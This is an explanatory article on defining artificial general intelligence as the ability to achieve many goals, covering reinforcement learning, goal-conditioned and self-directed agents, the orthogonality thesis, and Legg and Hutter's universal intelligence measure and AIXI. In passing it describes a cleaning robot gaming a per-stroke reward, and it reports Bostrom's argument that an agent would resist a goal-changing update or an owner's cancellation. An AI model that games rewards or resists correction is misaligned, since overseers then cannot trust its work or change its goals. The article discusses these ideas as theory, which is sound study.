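# Artificial general intelligence as the ability to pursue many different goals in the real world

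## What are agents, goals and rewards, and why define intelligence by them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an artificial system that is intelligent across many kinds of problems, unlike a system built for chess or for reading X-rays. One long-standing definition, among several, is that general intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, including goals and situations that nobody listed in advance. Under this definition, a system's intelligence depends on what it can achieve, regardless of whether it works like a human mind.

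The view is closely tied to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behavior brings more of a numerical signal called reward. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of learning could produce a generally intelligent machine. Their argument uses a few basic terms, most of which can be illustrated with an example from a kitchen.

### Observation, action, reward

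An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from. For example, a robot whose job is to keep a kitchen clean might observe a camera image of dirty plates and a dirty worktop. Its control program picks an action, such as moving the sponge to the left. The kitchen changes slightly, and a new image arrives along with a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. Here, a dirt detector on the ceiling produces the reward, which is higher when the surfaces are cleaner. The cycle then repeats.

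Researchers usually draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent's decisions fully control. The robot's motors, which can jam, and its dirt detector therefore belong to the environment, even though they are inside its casing. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explained that reward has to come from outside the agent, because an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the set-up meaningless. They thought the most accurate picture would contain a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for convenience they treated that system as part of the environment.

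A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, given its situation or its history. In symbols, π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a after a history h of observations, rewards and earlier actions. A policy can be a simple rule such as "wipe any visible stain" or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. A reinforcement learning system learns by changing its policy based on the rewards that followed its past actions.

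### Reward over time

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and that requires some way of comparing reward now with reward later. The standard device is discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has the total worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot can either wipe around the dirty dishes, which earns 3 points immediately and nothing afterwards, or wash up first, which earns nothing for three steps and then 5 points. With γ = 0.9, washing up is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 5, or about 3.65 points, which is more than the quick wipe earns. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only about 0.63 points, so the quick wipe is better. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a job never ends. For example, one point per step forever has a discounted total of 10 points at γ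 = 0.9.

Nothing in the kitchen determines which value of γ is right. Legg and Hutter illustrated this with a simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. One agent always picks at random. Another picks 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then picks at random. The random agent does better over the first 100 steps, and the other does far better over the next few thousand. In the limit, both average the same reward per step. Judging which agent is better therefore requires a preference about when rewards arrive.

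A value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy. This can differ sharply from the immediate reward. A sink full of soaking pans earns nothing, but it has a high value for a robot on its way to those 5 points, and the value climbs from 3.65 to 4.05, 4.5 and finally 5 as the reward gets closer. An agent that looked only at the next reward would always choose the quick wipe. Each value is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation (0 + 0.9 × 4.05 ≈ 3.65). This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm work backwards from the values of later situations to those of earlier ones, and a large part of reinforcement learning consists of methods for estimating values well.

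The standard mathematical model of agents and rewards is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of every next state and reward given the current state and action, usually with a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. This assumption fails in a real kitchen if the robot relies only on its current camera image. A closed dishwasher looks the same whether the plates inside are clean or dirty, so the robot must remember whether it ran the machine. Legg and Hutter used a more general model, in which the agent's choices and the environment's responses may both depend on the entire history.

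### Goals, and goals that serve other goals

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If a clean kitchen is the robot's terminal goal, finding the sponge and recharging the battery are instrumental goals.

Designers who mix the two up get odd results. If the owner tries to speed up learning by giving the robot a point for each stroke of the sponge, the robot can earn points indefinitely by wiping a spotless worktop while the dirty plates pile up. The usual advice is therefore to reward the outcome and let the learner find the means.

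This distinction also means that an agent can behave in varied ways without having varied terminal goals. Over a week the robot might descale a kettle, trap a mouse and order detergent, all to serve one terminal goal. Whether such variety in means amounts to general intelligence is disputed.

Legg and Hutter considered three ways to give an agent a goal. A designer can build the goal in, but then each agent has only one. Someone can state the goal in words, which works for people but, as they noted, not for a dog or a cat. The third way is reward, which they chose because it assumes so little about the agent. Although a reward-driven agent always has the same goal in the narrow sense of getting more reward, its goal in a broader sense is as flexible as the environment, since reward can depend on winning a game in one place and solving a puzzle in another. They compared this to training an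 animal with treats. Twenty years later, language models routinely follow written instructions, so machines can also be given goals in words, and the lack of an alternative is no longer a reason to choose reward.

### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Most machine learning works from examples that contain the right answer. In supervised learning, people supply labelled data, such as thousands of photographs marked "clean" or "dirty", and the system learns to label new ones. In imitation learning, the system learns from recordings of human cleaners to predict what a cleaner would do next.

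Reward gives the robot less information than being shown the right action would. If a quick wipe earns three points, the robot can find out whether another action would have earned five only by trying it. It therefore has to divide its time between actions that have worked so far and actions that might work better, a trade-off that researchers call exploration versus exploitation. Reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it, so the robot has to work out which of a hundred earlier moves was responsible. But the robot does not need a human who already knows how to do the job, and in principle it can learn to do the job better than anyone who could have shown it how.

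The language-model agents of 2026 combine both kinds of learning. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of mostly human-made text. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that this requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program and receives rewards based on human ratings or automatic tests. Developers also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop, often starting during reinforcement learning. The commands the model writes are its actions, and the results are its observations.

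### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. The word "computational" excludes strength and money, which also help people achieve goals but are not intelligence. Asked for a solid definition that didn't refer to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

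The definition also depends on what counts as a goal, which raises the question of whether a thermostat has one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, addressed this in 2016. According to Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton*, he borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on the observer. An engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring gains little by speaking of its goals, but speaking of the kitchen robot's goals would help an observer a good deal in understanding why it fetches a new sponge after the old one tears.

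Psychologists had been defining intelligence for much longer. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter started from six well-known definitions, including Walter Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and David Wechsler's, which includes acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. From these they took the ideas of an agent that interacts with an environment, some measure of success, and situations that the agent could not have anticipated and must learn to handle. None of the six contains the word "goal", but Legg and Hutter inferred it because success implies an objective, and without an objective an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. Their one-sentence summary was that intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

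The sentence became better known through their later survey. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and argued that many of them express the same thing in different words. Of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, ten explicitly mention goals or ends. James Albus, for example, defined success as achieving subgoals that support a system's "ultimate goal", which matches the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals. Only a handful of the 35 definitions by psychologists mention goals or ends. The rest refer to learning, judgement, abstract thought or adapting to new situations, and Edwin Boring's reads, in full, "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Legg and Hutter replied that abilities such as learning and understanding are implicit in their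 own definition, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the goal-centred reading more a proposal for unifying the other definitions than a consensus they had found.

Their definition also leaves out how efficiently an agent uses resources. Ray Kurzweil's definition in the same collection requires the best use of limited resources, including time, and Pei Wang's requires adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, denies that current systems are truly intelligent, partly because they have to take in the entire internet and use vast computing power on simple queries. That inefficiency wouldn't count against them if the only standard were the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

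The sentence can be stated mathematically, because agents, environments and success measured as reward all have exact definitions. Legg and Hutter used it to build a formula for intelligence, which they set out at greater length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

### Where the name came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has a separate history. The earliest use that its later advocates know of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud. He warned that such systems, together with molecular manufacturing, could upset the military balance. He meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from people in nearly any industrial or military operation. His standard was whether machines could replace human brains, and it had little to do with goals.

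The phrase did not catch on until others came up with it independently. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and that its working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later Hutter's co-author and a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The main rival was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess machine like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning systems that people build or train for a fixed task or a small family of tasks. He conceded that "general" was not quite right, because every real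 system will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

Generality and level of ability are separate scales, as Musser's article points out. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Much public discussion confuses the two or leaves both undefined. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had given a definition or a test.

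If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals, reinforcement learning seems like a natural way to build it, because it trains agents to achieve goals. Whether it is depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Can a reward express every goal, as Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds?
2. Would maximising a single reward be enough to call forth all the abilities that make up general intelligence?
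3. Does training by reward work in practice, so that agents come out of it able to take on goals they have never met?
4. What goals does such training leave the agent with, and are they the ones its designers had in mind?

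## What would it mean for one agent to pursue many different terminal goals?

An agent that can achieve many goals could be any of four different kinds of machine. Suppose the kitchen robot now looks after a whole house.

- It might have one terminal goal, a clean house, and pursue dozens of subgoals to get there.
- It might take on whatever goal its owner gives it, such as laundry today and a birthday cake tomorrow.
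- It might have a single goal, but the manufacturer could have built the same robot with almost any other.
- It might care about several things for their own sake, or choose its goals itself.

A robot can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and not all of them involve more than one terminal goal.

### One terminal goal and many subgoals

Suppose a robot's only terminal goal is reward from its dirt detector. In Legg and Hutter's terms, this goal is fixed in the narrow sense and flexible in the broad one. If the owner replaces the dirt detector with a sensor on the cat's food bowl, the same robot will have to learn to feed the cat.

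Nobody tells the robot about the swap, so it has to work out its new job from the rewards. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that this makes results hard to interpret, as it does in tests on animals, because it is hard to separate solving a task from finding out what the task is. A robot that leaves the bowl empty may be bad at handling cat food, or it may not have discovered that filling the bowl earns a reward.

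Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to keep its terminal goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. The robot will stop looking for the sponge once it discovers the dishwasher, but it would try to avoid a software update that made it care about gardening instead.

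### An agent that takes the goal it is given

A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of a goal as an input, alongside its observations, so people can give it a new goal without changing the reward and waiting for it to learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal for such an agent as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The description can be a set of coordinates, a picture of the desired result, or a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer".

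Many of these agents choose actions with an action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q(s, a, g) is the same quantity when the goal is g. According to Colas and colleagues, the idea of using one agent for many goals goes back to Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. A 2011 system called Horde kept a separate value function for each goal and updated all of them from the same experience. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues replaced these separate functions with a single neural network that takes the goal as an input, and found that it generalised well to new goals.

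For a small example, imagine five spots in a row on a worktop, labelled A to E, with a mug on the middle one, C. The robot can push the mug one spot left or right. A push earns 0 if it puts the mug on the goal spot, which ends the attempt, and −1 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9, and assume the robot makes the best pushes from then on. If the goal is A, a push to the left leaves only one more push to make, and that one earns 0:

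Q(C, left, A) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1

If the goal is E, the same push sends the mug the wrong way, and the robot needs three more pushes to finish:

Q(C, left, E) = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0 = −2.71

The values are reversed for pushing right, at −2.71 for A and −1 for E. A robot that always picks the action with the higher value will push the mug left when the goal is A and right when the goal is E.

These numbers are hard to learn because an untrained robot mostly fails. Suppose the goal is E, and the robot, still moving at random, pushes the mug left twice and runs out of time with it on A. It earns −1 for each push, as it would for any other failed pair of pushes, so the rewards contain almost no information about what to do differently.

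*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from such failures. It gives the example of a hockey player who shoots to the right of the net and could conclude that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the agent did reach. If A had been the goal, the robot's two pushes would have earned −1 and 0. From this it can learn that Q(B, left, A) = 0, and therefore that Q(C, left, A) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Relabelling the first push with B as its goal adds Q(C, left, B) = 0, so the one failure produces three correct values.

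The trick works because the mug moves the same way whatever the robot was trying to do. It also requires that a goal satisfied by a given state be easy to name, as it is for the position of a mug. None of the three values is for reaching E, so a robot that kept its values in a lookup table would have to wait until the mug happened to land there. A neural network may instead generalise from the cases it has seen and learn to push towards the goal.

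Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on strings of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm managed strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling it easily managed 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ possible strings. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in its observations.

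The arm also learned faster by practising many target positions than by practising only one, so Andrychowicz and colleagues advised training on several goals even when only one matters. Researchers still build on the method, for example in *GCHR* (2025).

### Is a goal from the owner a terminal goal?

Suppose the owner tells a goal-conditioned robot to wash the mugs, and it does. It may be pursuing clean mugs for their own sake, or it may be a reward-seeker that has learned that following instructions earns reward. In the second case, it still has one fixed goal in the narrow sense, which is reward, and washing the mugs is a means to it. The two robots would behave identically during training.

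Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, and one of their tools is reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, they take this as evidence that it has a goal. If it keeps going there, it is probably acting out of habit.

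The household robot needs two such tests, because a robot that keeps washing mugs after the reward stops could have clean mugs as a goal or just be repeating a habit.

| What drives the robot | The owner disconnects the reward | The owner moves the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It keeps washing | It reaches for the old place |
| Clean mugs | It keeps washing | It fetches the sponge from the new place |
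| Reward | It stops washing | It fetches the sponge from the new place |

The robot has to know about each change, or its behaviour will show only that it has not noticed. It must also have little chance to relearn, since enough retraining would alter a habit too. Many systems stop receiving reward once training ends, so an experimenter would have to change what those systems believe about reward.

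Neither test rules out the possibility that the robot's terminal goal is to do what its owner asks. The owner could check by cancelling the order halfway through. By Bostrom's argument, a robot with clean mugs as a terminal goal has a reason to resist, because fewer mugs will end up clean if it obeys. A robot whose terminal goal is obedience would stop washing. So an agent that readily swaps one goal for another probably doesn't hold any of them as a terminal goal in Bostrom's sense. It can still be very general, because the definition of general intelligence covers only what an agent can achieve, not why it tries.

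### One design that could have almost any goal

Suppose the manufacturer sells a second model, identical to the first except that its terminal goal is to fold as many napkins as possible. Each robot has one terminal goal, but the manufacturer could have chosen many others. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about this kind of variety. It holds that nearly any terminal goal (Bostrom's term is "final goal") could in principle belong to an agent of nearly any intelligence, high or low. He pictured intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with each possible agent as a point.

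He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so a better search does not favour one goal over another. He allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine the goal they want.

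Realising that folding napkins is pointless would not necessarily make a highly intelligent robot stop. Bostrom noted that, under David Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire to fold napkins could override them, or the robot could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

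Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but observed that the man could still be excellent at planning.

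Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected that this relies on a narrow notion of intelligence. They accepted that any goal can go with what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But people who worry about superintelligent machines usually mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this is a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that surpasses people in almost every domain could not do the same.

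The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that the machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely change it. Suppose the napkin robot wonders whether it should care for the family instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many folded napkins each would lead to, and by that standard its present goal nearly always wins. Häggström's exceptions are mostly bargains and threats. In one, a more powerful machine promises a paperclip-maximising AI 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changes its goal, and threatens to destroy it and its paperclips if it refuses. The AI changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

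This reply is convincing for an agent with one precisely specified goal, but it less clearly applies to agents whose goals are vague or in conflict, as human goals often are. Häggström attributed human changes of heart to confusion about what our final goals are, if we have any. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is worthier, Häggström said that a machine that switched for this reason would never really have had the goal of making paperclips, only the goal of making them until something worthier came along. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim true partly by definition.

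The dispute also depends on whether objective moral facts exist. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if they do, and if a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to. Häggström conceded that moral realism, the view that such facts exist, leaves part of the question unsettled. Bostrom answered that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. *Against Coercion* assumes the AI has this faculty by supposing that it is a genuine moral agent, so the paper does not show that every highly intelligent machine would have it.

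*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This does not refute Bostrom's thesis about which agents are possible, because that thesis covers machines that did not evolve. But it is a reason not to assume that one can change a learning system's goal without changing anything else about the system.

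Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goals shape its picture of the world. Someone crossing a busy road attends to the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi attends to which cars are free. A robot that has only ever cleaned may sort everything in the house by how dirty it gets. If the manufacturer changed its goal to folding napkins, it would probably have to relearn a good deal before it could fold them well.

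A weaker form of the thesis survives these objections. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts it, high capability does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

### Several goals at once

The robot might instead care about two things for their own sake, such as a clean house and quiet while the baby sleeps. Animals seem to be like this. Abel and Ho mention a proposal that hunger and thirst are separate, basic pursuits, and Amir and colleagues note that a rat prefers different routes through a maze depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

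A common way to handle several goals is to weight them, for example 0.7 for cleanliness and 0.3 for quiet. Colas and colleagues describe agents whose goal at any moment is a set of weights like these. Once someone fixes the weights, the agent has a single number to maximise, so we could equally well describe it as having one terminal goal with two parts. People disagree about whether every combination of goals can be reduced to one number this way.

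Abel and Ho draw attention to a different problem. Goals combine easily, but the behaviours that serve them do not. They imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese. In one situation it also wants a small blue piece off to one side, and the best route bends that way. In another it wants a small pink piece on the other side, and the best route bends the opposite way. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, and it misses both small pieces. If the rat combines the goals first and then plans, it finds a route that collects all three. In their notation, π*_A is the best behaviour for goal A and ⊕ means "combined with", so that

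π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_{A⊕B}

The household robot can make the same mistake. Suppose it stands 10 metres from the sink, and halfway there a dirty mug sits 4 metres to the left of the direct line and a dirty plate sits 4 metres to the right. The robot has the best route for bringing each one to the sink. If it averages the two routes, it passes midway between the mug and the plate and arrives at the sink with neither.

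Averaging the values Q(s, a, g) for the two goals would not solve the problem in general, because the value for the mug is calculated as if the robot will ignore the plate from then on, and the value for the plate as if it will ignore the mug. A robot that has mastered a thousand separate chores may therefore still fail at a new combination of two of them. It has to combine the goals themselves and work out new behaviour for the combined goal, which is easier if it has a world model, or knowledge of what its actions are likely to cause. Abel and Ho point to work by Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues that does this for some kinds of reward. Under certain assumptions, the method lets designers join goals with "and", "or" and "not", as in "tidy the bedroom and do not wake the baby".

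### Agents that choose their own goals

Colas and colleagues call agents that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". Their environment has states and actions but no reward. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal and acts. It then relabels the attempt with a goal that fits what happened, scores it with its own measure of success, and updates its policy. Simple versions choose from goals and success measures that the designers supply, while more advanced ones also learn to represent new goals. A household robot left alone might try to build a tower of six mugs, drop the fourth, count the attempt as a success at building a tower of three, and try for four next.

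Whether an agent sets its own goals depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundary. Colas and colleagues illustrate this with Agent57, a game-playing system that begins each episode by selecting how much weight to give the game's rewards and a bonus for exploring. If the component that selects these weights counts as part of the agent, the agent chooses its own goals; otherwise, its goals come from outside.

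Self-chosen goals may not be terminal either. Designers often make the agent favour goals on which it is improving quickly. One could say that such an agent has a single terminal goal, to improve, and that the goals it chooses, such as stacking mugs, are means to it.

Language models have made such agents much easier to build because the models can write goals in plain words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) extended an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting so that it could also generate its own tasks. *HERAKLES* (2025) handles increasingly complex self-chosen goals by turning each goal the agent masters into a lower-level skill, which the agent can reuse as a single step toward a harder goal.

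Language models do not always choose goals that help them learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Some recipes contained clues to others, and a surprise test at the end covered all six. A player who found one recipe and kept repeating it would succeed throughout the rest of the game but fail the test. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating a single recipe or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little.

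A later experiment with newer models and a more open setting produced more varied behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen instances of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, each on its own copy of a simulated island for thirty hours. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task or reward. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, so only the agent's own files, including its notes, carried over.

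The agents climbed hills, built towers, went bowling with the rock and ran experiments on the island's physics. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set itself the challenge of hopping around it without touching the ground. Another accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart out of cubes in its memory. The agents' histories differed widely even though they all started from the same state. Eight agents reached the island's highest point, while one never set foot on a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures out of cubes.

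Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally beat new ones, although nobody had trained them for these tasks. When the researchers deleted the notes about one technique, performance fell on the task that needed it. Performance improved when they deleted a false belief from an agent's notes. The agents had therefore learned reusable skills without any reward, by writing down what they found.

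It is harder to say how far the agents chose these goals for themselves. The instructions in the main experiment described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, so the researchers supplied at least some of the motivation, though they did not suggest bowling. The agents also readily dropped one activity for another, which would be unexpected under Bostrom's argument if their goals were terminal.

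Agents have less freedom in scientific work than on the island. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds that current AI systems for scientific discovery generate their own subgoals, such as inspecting a particular candidate solution next, but only within problems that people have posed. It argues that they should eventually formulate the problems too, for instance by proposing a new benchmark or a new field to investigate.

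## How can ability across all goals and environments be measured?

Measuring an agent's ability across many environments requires a score for each environment and a rule for combining the scores. Legg and Hutter supplied both in *Universal Intelligence*. They defined the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is how well the policy does in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is how much that environment counts.

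### The score in one environment

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent following π can expect in μ. The reward comes from the environment, so the formula has no separate symbol for the goal. Swapping the kitchen robot's dirt detector for a sensor on the cat's bowl therefore creates a different environment. Adding up scores over all environments covers every goal that such rewards can express.

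Discounting future rewards would keep their total finite, but someone would have to choose the discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any factor below 1, some task requires planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on a discount factor, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This leaves the choice about timing to whoever describes the environment. Someone who describes a real kitchen this way, for example, must still decide how to spread at most one point of reward over the years.

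An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. A coin toss qualifies, because a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the result.

### The weight of each environment

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly has a very high K because no much shorter program can print it. Each extra bit in K(μ), the complexity of environment μ, halves that environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with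 a K of 20 bits.

The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but then gives 58. Nothing in the data rules out 58, but an intelligent person chooses the simpler pattern, and the weights favour agents that do the same. The No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to this measure because the theorem assumes equal weights.

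Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist scores 1 in the first and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Second | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Third | 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist, which is an undesirable result for a measure of general intelligence. This happens because the first environment has 76% of the total weight, and the generalist scores higher only if that share is below 70%.

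Legg and Hutter expected real specialists to do badly on their measure. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They also described simple agents that the measure ranks sensibly. One records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and it scores higher than an agent that acts at random. A version that also remembers its last two actions does even better, for instance in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent does something different from last time. Planning also helps, as in a playground environment where the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding brings over five times as much reward as resting for two steps, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose to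 rest.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the reference machine, the idealised universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 4 bits and the second takes 2. The generalist still scores 0.23, but the specialist falls to 0.0625, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

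Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. A change of 100 bits is tiny when K is a trillion bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because the weights depend exponentially on K. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change agents' rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

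### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), can also be read as the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that maximizes this expected reward. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For each possible action, it works out how much reward would follow under each program if it continued to choose well. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average reward.

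No agent can score higher than AIXI, but this is true almost by definition, because AIXI weights possible environments the same way the measure does.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. A limited version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This makes it computable, but it is still far too slow to use. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 80,000 years to choose one action. Much cruder approximations have had some success at simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part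 of the maze.

The measure has the same problem, so any practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable quantity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a quantity in his C-Test, in which people or machines complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d, has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test was that test-takers only have to watch and predict, whereas an agent has to act.

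### Bad priors

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that much can depend on the choice of reference machine. A universal prior assigns every computable environment a weight above zero, and each reference machine produces one such prior.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as wiping the same spot on the worktop forever, one can choose a machine that gives a very large weight to a particular environment. In that environment, everything is normal while the agent follows the policy, but if it ever does anything else, its reward falls to zero for good. An AIXI built on this machine starts out almost certain that it is in that environment. It never finds out otherwise, because it would have to stop wiping to test this belief, and it doesn't stop.

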